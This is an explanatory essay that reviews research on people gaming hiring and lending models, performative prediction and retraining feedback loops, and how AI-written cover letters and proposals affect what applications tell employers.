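Evidence from real people suggests the opposite. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a study in which 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated popular lending apps that use phone habits to decide who gets a loan, although financial regulations kept the researchers from making actual loans.

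The researchers first paid participants to change single habits, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, to measure how easily people could change each one. Participants could easily change how many texts they sent, but found it harder to change how many calls they received. Changing habits was also 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile than for someone at the 10th. The researchers used these estimates to build manipulation-aware models, which give less weight to habits that people can easily change.

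Participants could then earn up to 1,000 shillings in a week if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners or intelligent. The researchers randomly assigned them a standard model or a manipulation-aware one, and either hid the rule or disclosed it. The table shows the typical error in the payments across three targets: income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

| Model | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed | Increase |
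|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 | 23% |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.80 | $4.31 | 13% |

In their 2020 paper, Björkegren and colleagues put the cost of transparency at about 23% for standard models and about 8% with manipulation-aware ones. The 8% is what a decision-maker would lose by switching from a hidden standard model ($4.00) to a disclosed manipulation-aware one ($4.31). In the October 2025 version, they keep the 23% and revise the 8% to 9.3%. The new figure has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the true cost could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

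By the definition above, the price of opacity was negative for both types of model, since each did better when hidden. This conflicts with the simulations, perhaps because of two differences in design. The researchers told participants only the target and the reward, and they never gave anyone a hidden challenge after disclosing a rule for the same target, so participants had little chance to learn the hidden rule. People who tried to look like high earners without knowing the rule tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, although the rule rewarded the opposite. These responses were too noisy to be sure of. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when people have partly worked out a hidden rule.

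The payments also rose gradually with a person's score. Someone who slightly misjudged the rule earned slightly less, whereas a job applicant who scores just below a cutoff gets nothing. The experiment didn't test either explanation. If they are right, its results are a better guide to a lender that adjusts the size of a loan than to an employer that uses a cutoff score and has many applicants who share information.

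The disclosure was also unusually good, and simpler than most employers could give for a résumé model. An online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reproduces one of the rules as participants saw it: a base payment of 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants could also use sliders to see what different behavior would earn. The researchers had rounded the numbers because people in focus groups struggled with decimals.

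Keeping a rule secret doesn't make it valid, either. If a model predicts poorly, hiding it mostly protects a bad measure from gaming. In the 2020 paper, the phone habits the researchers used to predict income explained only about 2% of its variation, before anyone had a reason to game them.

### Telling people part of the rule

A decision-maker can also disclose part of its rule. An employer might announce that its coding interviews will cover lists and binary trees, and a lender might say that it ignores collateral. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) model this as publishing a set of possible rules that must include the real one. People start with beliefs about how likely each rule is, discard the ones the announcement excludes, and choose the change that gives them the best chance of acceptance after subtracting the effort or money it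 takes.

An employer can make more accurate decisions by partially disclosing its rule than by fully disclosing it. In one example, applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, those who start with at least 1.9 are qualified, and acceptance is worth the effort of raising a score by up to 1 point. If the employer announces its cutoff of 2, everyone who starts above 1 moves up to 2 and passes. Those who start between 1 and 1.9 are unqualified, so the rule is right about only 55% of applicants.

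Suppose the employer says only that the cutoff is either 1.8 or 2, and people think 1.8 is 90% likely. Someone who starts below 1.8 does best to aim for 1.8, because going on to 2 means raising their score another 0.2 for only a 10% greater chance of passing. Someone who already scores between 1.8 and 1.9 stays there for the same reason. People at 1.9 or above go on to 2, because the extra chance is worth the shorter distance. Only qualified people pass, and accuracy is 100%.

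This result depends on applicants being 90% confident in the wrong cutoff, 1.8. They already thought the cutoff was either 1.8 or 2, so they learn nothing new from the announcement. The 45% of people who start between 0.9 and 1.8 all spend effort to reach 1.8, and the employer rejects them. The announcement is true, but an employer that used it this way would benefit from a mistake it could have corrected.

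Employers would also struggle to decide what to disclose. Cohen and colleagues prove that choosing the best announcement is NP-hard when people's beliefs can take any form, though it is easy in some simple cases, such as when people consider every cutoff in a range equally likely. Most employers have little idea what applicants believe about their models.

### Past rules and random rules

Applicants can often learn last year's rule even if this year's is secret. For example, universities in some centralized admissions systems publish their past cutoffs. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that updates its rule as people arrive one at a time. Each person responds to a weighted average of past rules, with older rules counting for less.

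They find that hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes in the worst case. One factor in the increase depends on how far back people remember past rules, and is about 10 if each rule counts for 0.9 times as much as the one after it. The other is how many different starting profiles people could alter to look the same. People who know the rule and can't pass it leave their features alone, so the decision-maker sees their real profile. People who are guessing may change their features and still fail, and then the decision-maker can't tell which profile they started with. These bounds are for the least favorable sequence of applicants, so they show that secrecy can greatly increase mistakes, but not that it usually does.

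Adding chance to the rule can also make gaming less worthwhile. Suppose the employer in the running example publishes a lottery that raises the chance of acceptance steadily from 0% at a score of −1 to 100% at a score of 1. Each extra unit adds 50 percentage points to the chance, which is worth 1 to the applicant and costs 1, so nobody gains by raising their score. The lottery misjudges 18.4% of applicants, compared with 47.7% for a public cutoff of 0, and qualified people spend nothing on raising their scores. But a qualified applicant with a score of 0.5 has a one-in-four chance of rejection, which the employer could explain only as bad luck.

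The lottery also never does as well as the cutoff of 2, which makes no errors. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study a decision-maker that learns over time. If it draws a rule at random and hides the draw, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of people it judges. If it reveals the drawn rule before people respond, it can keep these extra mistakes to roughly the square root of that number, so four times as many applicants lead to only about twice as many extra mistakes. They also prove that when some rule could judge everyone correctly, randomizing can't, over a long enough run, improve on the lower limit on mistakes already known for rules without chance. Björkegren and colleagues object to randomizing because it undermines the goal of letting people know how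 a model evaluates them.

### Misreading a public rule

People can misunderstand a rule even when it is published. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a study in which participants knew which features a model used and how much each one counted. They tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias grew when the model had more features or more uneven weights. When the weights were similar, some people put too much effort into whichever feature started lowest.

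The same misreading of a rule can lead one person to do too little and another to do too much. Suppose an employer counts a skills test for 70% and an essay for 30%, and requires 70 points overall, but applicants believe the weights are 60% and 40%. An applicant with 50 on the test and 80 on the essay has 59 points but thinks they have 62. They raise their test score to just over 63, which would be enough under the believed weights, and fail with 68.3. An applicant with 80 on the test and 50 on the essay already passes with 71 points, but thinks they have 68 and does unnecessary work.

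Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an employer can do better or worse with applicants who are bad at gaming than with perfectly rational ones. It can do worse when many qualified people fall short or don't try while unqualified people overshoot and get in. Models that assume people understand a published rule perfectly can therefore overstate or understate how much disclosure benefits the employer. An employer that publishes its weights without checking how people read them may still have some of the problems of a hidden rule.

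### When one AI tool guesses for everyone

None of these studies covers applicants who rely on a shared AI tool to guess the rules. The Kenyan participants had to work out the rules for themselves, and the simulated borrowers each had a separate estimate. What follows is inference from the models.

A shared tool could make better guesses if it learned the outcomes of thousands of applications. It would have far more examples than any one person's friends could supply, and it could give people with few connections the information they lack. But a chatbot that drafts a CV usually never finds out whether the applicant got an interview, so its advice reflects what people have written about hiring, which may be out of date or wrong for that employer. More data also wouldn't remove the problem, since the price of opacity in the loan simulation was still about 4 points with 4,096 examples.

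The tool could also give everyone the same wrong guess. Suppose the cutoff is 2 and each guess is equally likely to be 1.9 or 2.1. If applicants guess independently, about half make each mistake, and every employer misjudges about 26% of them. If they all use one tool, the average error over many employers is the same, but each employer's error is either 4.0% or 47.7%. When it is 47.7%, nearly every qualified applicant fails, and the employer may conclude that it has a weak pool. Someone who uses the same tool to apply to several employers with similar rules could fail everywhere for the same reason.

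A mistake that everyone shares is at least much easier to anticipate than thousands of independent ones, because an employer can use the same tool and see what it recommends. If the employer learned that everyone was aiming for 1.9, it could lower its cutoff to 1.9 and reduce its error from 47.7% to 4.0%, as long as the tool's advice stayed the same. Ghalme and colleagues show more generally that a decision-maker that knows how people will respond to each possible rule can learn a good rule from enough data.

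People could also use AI tools to aim above their estimate of the cutoff. In the example, an applicant who believes the cutoff is 1.9 but aims for 2.1 passes with only 0.2 of extra change. People changing their features by hand might not think this margin worth the effort, but an AI tool may add it with almost no extra effort. Qualified people would then be less likely to fall just short of a hidden cutoff. But unqualified people could use the same margin, and if AI makes all changes easy enough, the cutoff stops separating qualified from unqualified people, whether or not it is secret.

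AI would probably change the effect of disclosure too. Software that reads the published weights can calculate the easiest way to pass, without the misreadings that Ebrahimi and colleagues found. Fewer qualified people would fail by accident, but gaming would be more precise than it was in Kenya, where people's responses were noisy even when they could see the rule. The loss for standard models could therefore exceed 23% when applicants have AI help. Manipulation-aware models might also lose their advantage, because they rely on estimates of how hard each feature is to change, and those estimates would predate the AI tools.

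## When a model is retrained on behavior it caused

Employers and lenders usually retrain their models on recent data, partly because people change their behavior in response to the models. That data includes behavior the old model caused, and people will respond to the new model too. An employer that retrains every year may eventually reach a model that needs no further changes, or it may have to keep updating the model indefinitely as applicants adapt.

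### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative prediction* is prediction by a model whose deployment changes the data it later receives. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the prediction makes default more likely. Other predictions make themselves less accurate, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet and drivers fill it in response.

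Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both shares between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so some forecast from 0 to 1 must be exactly right.

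Perdomo and colleagues extend the idea to models that make a separate prediction for each person. They write θ (theta) for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Deploying the model produces a distribution of data, D(θ), which describes the features and outcomes the decision-maker will then see. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on that distribution:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over people Z drawn from D(θ)

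Here the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about one person. θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data. Strategic classification is the special case in which D(θ) comes from people's best responses to a rule.

### Stable models and optimal models

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower error on the data that this one caused, so retraining it on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data it would itself cause.

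A decision-maker can check whether its model is stable by retraining on data it already has and seeing whether the model changes. It can't tell from that data whether the model is optimal, because the data doesn't show how people would respond to a model it has never deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

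### When repeated retraining settles down

Suppose a lender predicts how many payments its average borrower will miss in a year, and charges more interest when the prediction is higher. With a prediction of 0, borrowers would miss 1 payment on average. Each additional missed payment the lender predicts leads them to miss e more, so the average outcome is 1 + eθ, where θ is the last prediction. If the lender minimizes squared error, each retraining sets the new prediction equal to the average outcome under the previous one.

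| Retraining | Prediction when e = 0.5 | Prediction when e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3rd | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4th | 1.875 | 8.125 |
| Long run | 2 | grows without limit |

The stable prediction is 1/(1 − e), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by e. When e is 0.5, the distance halves each time and the prediction converges to 2. When e is 1.5, the formula gives −2, which makes no sense because missed payments can't be negative, and each retraining moves the prediction further from that value. When e is exactly 1, there is no stable prediction.

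Real borrowers with monthly payments can't miss more than 12 a year, so with e at 1.5, the lender's prediction would reach 12 at the fifth retraining and stay there. The model would then be stable and perfectly accurate, even though these borrowers would have missed only one payment each if the lender had predicted none.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data responds weakly enough to the model and the loss has a suitable shape.

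*Sensitivity* means that a change in the model's parameters can move the data by at most e times the size of that change. The data's movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Sensitivity rules out sudden jumps, such as an outcome that is 1 whenever the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With that outcome, retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no prediction is stable.

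*Strong convexity* requires the loss to curve upward by at least some amount γ as the parameters move away from their best values. This rules out flat losses, where a tiny change in the data can move the best model a long way. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is flat and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 no matter how weak the feedback is.

*Smoothness* requires the slope of the loss to change by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters. This rules out losses with kinks or jumps, such as a count of wrong yes-or-no decisions.

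Under these assumptions, retraining converges whenever e is less than γ/β, and each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most eβ/γ. For squared error γ and β are equal, so in the lending example the limit is e = 1. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does not hold. They also show that the stable and optimal models are close when feedback is weak, provided the loss doesn't change too quickly with the data.

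One experiment used credit data from 18,357 people and simulated them changing three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, in response to the model. Retraining converged in a few rounds when the response was weak and failed when it was strong. A variant that adjusts the model a little at a time also converged when the response was weak, although none of the settings met the theorem's condition for that variant. The conditions are therefore cautious, and a decision-maker's model may still converge when they aren't met.

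If retraining fails, a more sophisticated method may not help either. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once feedback is even slightly stronger than the limit, finding an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm. This holds even for squared error and data that shifts linearly with the parameters. The result covers the worst case for models with many parameters, whereas the lending example has only one, which is easy to solve for. A decision-maker could force convergence by adding a penalty that makes the loss more curved, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the stable models worth finding.

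### More accurate by widening a gap

The stable and optimal models coincide in the lending example, but they often differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, whose flip could represent whether an employer's new recruit succeeds. Suppose half the recruits come from school A, for which X is +1, and half from school B, for which X is −1. The model predicts that a recruit's chance of success is 1/2 + θX. Managers give better projects to recruits with higher predictions, so the actual chance is 1/2 + (m + eθ)X, where m measures the difference between the schools that would exist anyway and e measures how strongly managers react to the predictions.

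Each retraining replaces θ with m + eθ, so the stable value is m/(1 − e). Under squared error, the performative risk is 1/4 − 2θ(m + eθ) + θ², which is lowest when θ is m/(1 − 2e). The table uses m = 0.1 and e = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Predicted success, A and B | Actual success, A and B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 0.2500 |
| Trained on that data | 0.1 | 60%, 40% | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0.2350 |
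| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3%, 36.7% | 63.3%, 36.7% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 70%, 30% | 65%, 35% | 0.2300 |

The stable model predicts both schools' success rates exactly. The optimal model is wrong by five percentage points for each school but has a lower squared error. Its exaggerated predictions lead managers to treat the two groups more differently, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

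Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing error *learning* and *steering*. Learning fits the model to current data, while steering changes the data to make it easier to fit. In the example, moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the error by 0.0044 on the current data, but the change in recruits' outcomes then lowers it by 0.0067.

In every row of the table, half of all recruits succeed, so a more accurate model doesn't give the employer more successful recruits. It only moves success from school B to school A. The stable model also has a validity problem if the employer wants to measure ability. It predicts that 63.3% of recruits from school A will succeed, which is 13.3 points above the overall rate, and a quarter of that advantage comes from managers reacting to the predictions.

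### Accurate predictions that explain nothing

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) separates accuracy from usefulness more sharply. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proves that a decision-maker can always find calibrated predictions efficiently and can keep them calibrated within many groups of people at once. This holds however the predictions affect outcomes, even if a small change in a prediction changes outcomes abruptly.

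The method uses existing algorithms that predict one outcome at a time and correct for their past errors. Researchers designed these algorithms to stay calibrated even if an opponent picks each outcome after seeing the prediction, so they can also handle outcomes that merely react to it. After many rounds, the decision-maker keeps every version of the model it has used and picks one at random for each new person.

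Perdomo then constructs a case in which such predictions are worthless. Suppose an event is one percentage point more likely than predicted when the prediction is 50% or less, and one point less likely when the prediction is higher, so no single prediction is right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, but the event then happens about half the time and the predictions explain none of the variation. The squared error is about 0.25, as bad as it can be in this example. If the forecaster had always predicted 0%, the event would have happened 1% of the time and the error would have been 0.01.

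A low error doesn't make a prediction useful either. Always predicting 100% also has an error of 0.01, because the event then happens 99% of the time. If the event is a loan default, the lender and its borrowers would much prefer the prediction of 0%, but both predictions have the same squared error. A decision-maker that cares which outcome occurs has to include the outcome in its objective, and Perdomo notes that the framework allows this.

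The calibration guarantee covers predictions that change outcomes but don't change features. It applies to a school that gives extra help to pupils whom a model expects to drop out, but not to applicants who rewrite their résumés. The method also requires the outcome for every person it makes a prediction about, and an employer doesn't have outcomes for rejected applicants.

### A stable cutoff that lets gaming through

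Changing features creates a different problem. In the earlier example of an employer with a single cutoff, applicants who start at 0 or above can do the job, and people will raise their scores by up to 2 units to pass. Suppose the employer starts with a cutoff of 0 and somehow learns everyone's true ability after each round. It then picks the cutoff, in steps of 0.1, that would have made the fewest errors on the scores it just saw, keeping the old one if there is a tie.

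In the first round, the unqualified people who start between −2 and 0 all submit a score of exactly 0. A cutoff of 0.1 would have kept them out, so the employer adopts it. Nearly all of them then move to 0.1, and the employer raises the cutoff again. The cutoff reaches 1 after ten retrainings and stays there. By then, equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people have moved to a score of 1, each group making up 34.1% of all applicants. A cutoff of 1.1 would have kept out the unqualified group but turned away a slightly larger number of qualified people.

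The cutoff of 1 is stable, although a cutoff of 2 would make no errors. The employer can't see this from its current scores, because people chose them to reach 1. It would have to predict how people would respond to a stricter cutoff, or try one. Qualified applicants might prefer that the cutoff stay at 1, since a stricter one is harder to reach.

Real employers see less than this one does. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which a lender's new data covers only the loans its old model approved. An employer with data only on the people it accepted can discover that it accepted too many, but it can't discover that it rejected too many unless it accepts some low-scoring applicants as a test.

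### When both sides keep adapting

Björkegren and colleagues, who ran the phone experiment in Kenya, also simulated a decision-maker that periodically retrains its model to keep up with gaming. They found that retraining may converge slowly or not at all.

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many lenders and borrowers adapting to each other. Lenders can be moderate or strict. Borrowers who can already repay choose whether to spend money on a stronger application. Those who can't repay choose between faking a good application and actually improving their ability to repay, which costs more. On each side, strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

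In the main version, moderate lenders can't detect faking. Strict lenders can, but they accept only borrowers who were already good and then strengthened their applications. Couto and colleagues set the value of a loan to a borrower at 50, the cost of improving at 5 and the cost of faking at 1. A lender gains 10 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one, and half of the borrowers are good. From each of 8,000 starting points, lenders ended up strict, good borrowers paid to strengthen their applications, and bad borrowers faked without success.

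These lenders classify everyone correctly, so their accuracy would look excellent. But good borrowers each spend 5 to show something that was already true. Bad borrowers have no reason to improve, because strict lenders would still reject them.

Changing one assumption can change the result entirely. If moderate lenders can detect every fake, 96% of starting points lead to an outcome where lenders are moderate, good borrowers spend nothing, and bad borrowers improve. Couto and colleagues also try a version in which strict lenders give *recourse*, advice to rejected people on what to change to be accepted. From most starting points, everyone then ends up improving, although good borrowers still pay for improvements they don't need.

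Other starting points in the recourse version lead to endless cycles. When most lenders are moderate, bad borrowers start faking because it is easier than improving. Lenders then become stricter, which makes improving worthwhile again. But strict lenders lose business from good borrowers who haven't strengthened their applications, so lenders relax and bad borrowers start faking again.

Couto and colleagues also find that faster retraining can lead to outcomes in which gaming by unqualified people prevails, so an employer shouldn't assume that updating its model every week will solve the problem. However, the lenders in the paper's model copy whichever threshold earns more instead of retraining on data. The payoffs are also invented, so the results show what could happen but not how often it happens in real markets.

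### How little of this anyone has tested

In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey the field and find few real-world experiments. To observe D(θ) directly, a researcher would have to deploy many models and record how people responded to each. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no one who has collected such a data set, and doing so could be very expensive or even unethical. Most studies take a real data set and add an invented rule for how people react, as Perdomo and colleagues did with the credit data.

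Timing is part of the difficulty. Drivers respond to a navigation app within hours, but loan applicants may take years to change their finances, and the lender then has to wait to see who repays. Studies in which predictions affect only outcomes are easier to run, and a few have used real data. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and likewise found that researchers had demonstrated many of the proposed methods only on theoretical models or synthetic data.

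The standard theory also assumes that people can respond to a model's exact parameters, which applicants almost never see. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it more realistic that people react to the model's outputs or to rough patterns in them, and some newer work assumes this. The mathematics shows how retraining can go wrong, but nobody has measured how strong the feedback is for a real hiring model, so an employer can't tell whether its own feedback is below the limit for convergence.

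### When many applicants use the same tool

Shared AI tools make two of the theory's assumptions less plausible. One is that deploying the same model always produces the same data. If a new chatbot makes it easier to tailor a résumé, an unchanged screening model will receive different applications. A model that was stable last year may then need retraining even though the employer changed nothing.

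The other assumption concerns sensitivity, or how much the population's behavior changes when the model changes. Individual applicants often respond in jumps, by adding a phrase to their résumé or leaving it out. When they decide separately, they jump at different points and the population as a whole changes gradually, but a shared tool can make them all jump together.

Suppose an employer's model gives some weight to the phrase "stakeholder management". If only applicants with that experience use the phrase, it is informative, and retraining gives it a weight of 0.8. The weight falls steadily as other applicants add the phrase, reaching 0.2 if they all do. If applicants decide separately, and the share of these others who add the phrase equals its current weight, the new weight is 0.8 − 0.6 times the old one. Starting from 0.8, repeated retraining gives weights of 0.32, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.54,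 and the weight eventually settles at 0.5.

Now suppose all the applicants use one tool, which estimates the weight and adds the phrase whenever the weight is at least 0.5. At a weight of 0.8, everyone adds the phrase, so retraining cuts the weight to 0.2. The tool then leaves the phrase out, and retraining raises the weight back to 0.8. This cycle repeats forever, and no weight is stable. The applicants and the employer's training method are the same as before, but a small change that moves the weight across 0.5 now changes every résumé at once.

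Thresholds on the employer's side can have a similar effect. Perdomo points out that the usual smoothness assumption already fails when a school gives extra attention to every pupil below a fixed score. Perdomo's result avoids that assumption, but it doesn't apply here because the tool changes features.

Retraining more cautiously helps only partly. Fybish and Susnjak describe methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps between versions. If the employer moves the weight only a tenth of the way toward its new value each time, the weight ends up between 0.47 and 0.53. But the tool still switches whenever the weight crosses 0.5, so the phrase repeatedly appears on every résumé and then disappears from those of people without the experience. The meaning of the phrase therefore keeps changing even though the weight looks almost stable.

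## What AI-written applications tell an employer

When every applicant's tool can add the same phrase to a résumé, employers can no longer use the phrase to tell who has the experience. The same could happen to whole cover letters. A letter that closely fit the job used to take some effort to write, and employers could learn something from an applicant's having made that effort. Economists call such a letter a *signal*, a feature that is informative because able people can produce it with less effort than others.

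### Spence's model with two writing costs

Michael Spence explained how signals work in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the main example. The same reasoning applies to application letters. Suppose half of a project's applicants would produce work worth $200 and the other half work worth $100. Employers can't tell them apart, but they compete for workers, so they pay what they believe each one's work is worth. A well-tailored letter takes an able worker $40 worth of time, because they quickly see what the project involves. It takes a less able worker slightly more than $100 worth.

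If employers pay $200 to workers who send such a letter and $100 to the rest, an able worker gains $60 by writing one, but a less able worker would lose money. Only able workers write letters, so employers are right to believe that those who do are able. Employers can identify able workers this way even if the letter contains nothing useful to them.

If both writing costs fall to zero, everyone sends a tailored letter, so employers learn nothing from the letters and pay everyone the average of $150. Less able workers gain $50. Able workers save $40 of effort but lose $50 in pay, so they end up $10 worse off.

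AI may also reduce writing costs without eliminating them. Suppose a worker gains $100 by being taken for able, and each point of letter quality costs an able worker $2 and a less able one $5. Able workers then need a 20-point letter to stand out, because matching it would cost a less able worker the full $100. That letter costs an able worker $40. If AI lowers the costs to $0.80 and $1 a point, able workers need a 100-point letter, which costs them $80. They spend twice as much, even though each point costs them less, because AI has cut less able workers' costs by a larger proportion.

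Vaccari's *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) finds this effect in a model where AI companies choose their technology and prices. AI can leave workers and employers worse off overall, even if employers still identify every able worker, because the extra letter-writing can outweigh what AI saves. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) likewise finds that access to AI makes the most skilled workers work harder when they use their output to prove their skill.

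### The argument that AI erodes validity

The argument that AI makes hiring decisions less valid has three premises:

- AI makes favorable text cheap to produce.
- AI helps weak applicants at least as much as strong ones.
- Employers have no other signal to use instead.

If all of these are true, employers will choose less able people on average. But if AI helps strong applicants much more than weak ones, the text of applications could become more informative. And if employers have a good substitute for letters, letters can lose their value without hiring getting worse.

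### How cheap tailored text has become

The best field evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers around the world compete for short remote jobs, such as building a website, by submitting a price and a written proposal. Anaïs Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. In April 2023 the platform gave some workers a tool that writes a proposal in one click from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers can't see who used it.

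Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post and understood the task. Proposals that workers had copied almost word for word from their earlier ones got no credit for tailoring. The average score, out of 18, was 5.2 before ChatGPT came out and 11.9 for proposals written with the job platform's AI writing tool in 2024. Even before ChatGPT, workers spent only about a minute and a half on the average application, so the tool didn't have to save them much time to make tailoring a weaker signal.

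Better scores after the launch could mean that better writers chose to use the tool. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, address this with a difference-in-differences design, using data from the same platform for January to September 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans got the tool, and the platform didn't announce it in advance. Cui and colleagues measured how much tailoring changed among workers with access, then subtracted the change among workers without it. The result is the effect of access, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. It also depends on any difference in GPT-4's effect on the two groups having settled by the launch, because OpenAI released GPT-4 a month earlier.

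Access to the AI tool raised tailoring by an average of 0.16 standard deviations across all of a worker's applications, including those written without the tool. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers submitted more than three quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute of requesting them. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, by about 5%, but that estimate didn't hold up when Cui and colleagues relaxed their assumptions.

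AI can improve a cover letter without making employers more interested in the applicant. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues report a spring 2024 experiment in which 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group ChatGPT and a short guide to using it, and blocked it for the rest. Recruiters from the four companies, who didn't know about the two groups, rated the letters written with ChatGPT more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, but were no more likely to want to interview the students who wrote them.

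The recruiters cared most about clarity and why the applicant wanted the job. ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by 39%, but it used longer words that made the letters harder to read. The recruiters didn't find the letters clearer. ChatGPT improved standard parts such as introductions but not the passages about motivation, although students repeatedly asked it for help with those passages. The students used ChatGPT 3.5, the best free version at the time. Current models are far more capable and may write about motivation more convincingly.

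### Whom AI helps most

Both field studies found that AI narrowed the gap between good and bad letters. On Freelancer.com, workers whose earlier proposals were one standard deviation better tailored than average gained about half as much from access to AI as the average worker. In the Dutch experiment, ChatGPT also helped weaker applicants most. But a poor writer can be an excellent programmer, so a smaller gap in writing doesn't prove that AI has narrowed the apparent gap in ability.

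In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) study this with a model and experiments. In the model, the quality of a person's pitch is the sum of their effort, their expertise, a boost from AI and luck. The evaluator knows that AI is available but not how much it helped any one person. How well the pitch indicates expertise depends on how the boost varies between people and whether experts tend to get more of it.

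The table shows how much of the variation in expertise remains unexplained after the evaluator reads the pitch. It covers a simple case in which expertise and luck vary by the same amount, as does the AI boost where it differs between people.

| AI boost | Variation in expertise left unexplained |
|---|---|
| No AI | 50% |
| Same for everyone | 50% |
| Varies, unrelated to expertise | 67% |
| Larger for non-experts (correlation −0.5) | 88% |
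| Larger for experts (correlation +0.5) | 44% |

In this model, a boost that is the same for everyone does no harm, because the evaluator can subtract it. A boost that varies between applicants does harm even if it is unrelated to expertise, because it adds noise. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), which studies how employers should adjust their requirements, gives the example of surgeons, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery. In the simple case, AI makes pitches more informative only if the correlation between boost and expertise is above about 0.37. The argument therefore doesn't need the premise that AI helps weak applicants at least as much as strong ones, since AI can make screening worse even if it helps strong applicants slightly more.

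Cowgill and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches and 801 who evaluated them. The writers applied for jobs in data science and consulting, or sought investment for education and retail businesses. Each had experience in only one of their two fields but wrote pitches for both, first without ChatGPT and then with it. The evaluators had hiring or investing experience and read eight pitches apiece. They knew which pitches were written with ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that each writer had worked in the field.

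ChatGPT raised the evaluators' quality ratings by about 4% and made the ratings more alike. The evaluators' average estimate of the share of experts stayed at 45%, but their errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. They were also willing to pay about $2 more per pitch for extra evidence such as a background check.

The 4% to 9% comes from logarithmic measures, which give more weight to changes in small errors. The average squared error rose from 0.30 to 0.31, a change too small to distinguish from chance. With ChatGPT, the share of estimates that were confident and right fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%. So ChatGPT mostly made evaluators less sure. Evaluators did poorly even without ChatGPT. About half of the pitches came from experts, so someone who answered 50% every time would have had a squared error of about 0.25, lower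 than the evaluators' 0.30.

The results depended on where the writers came from. For those from countries such as the United States and Britain, ChatGPT helped non-experts more, and errors rose by roughly 17% on the logarithmic measure of squared error. For those from countries such as Mexico, Poland and South Korea, it helped experts more, and errors fell by about as much. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who have worked in education know the English names of its products and ideas and can use them to get a better pitch from ChatGPT, which is harder for a newcomer with limited English.

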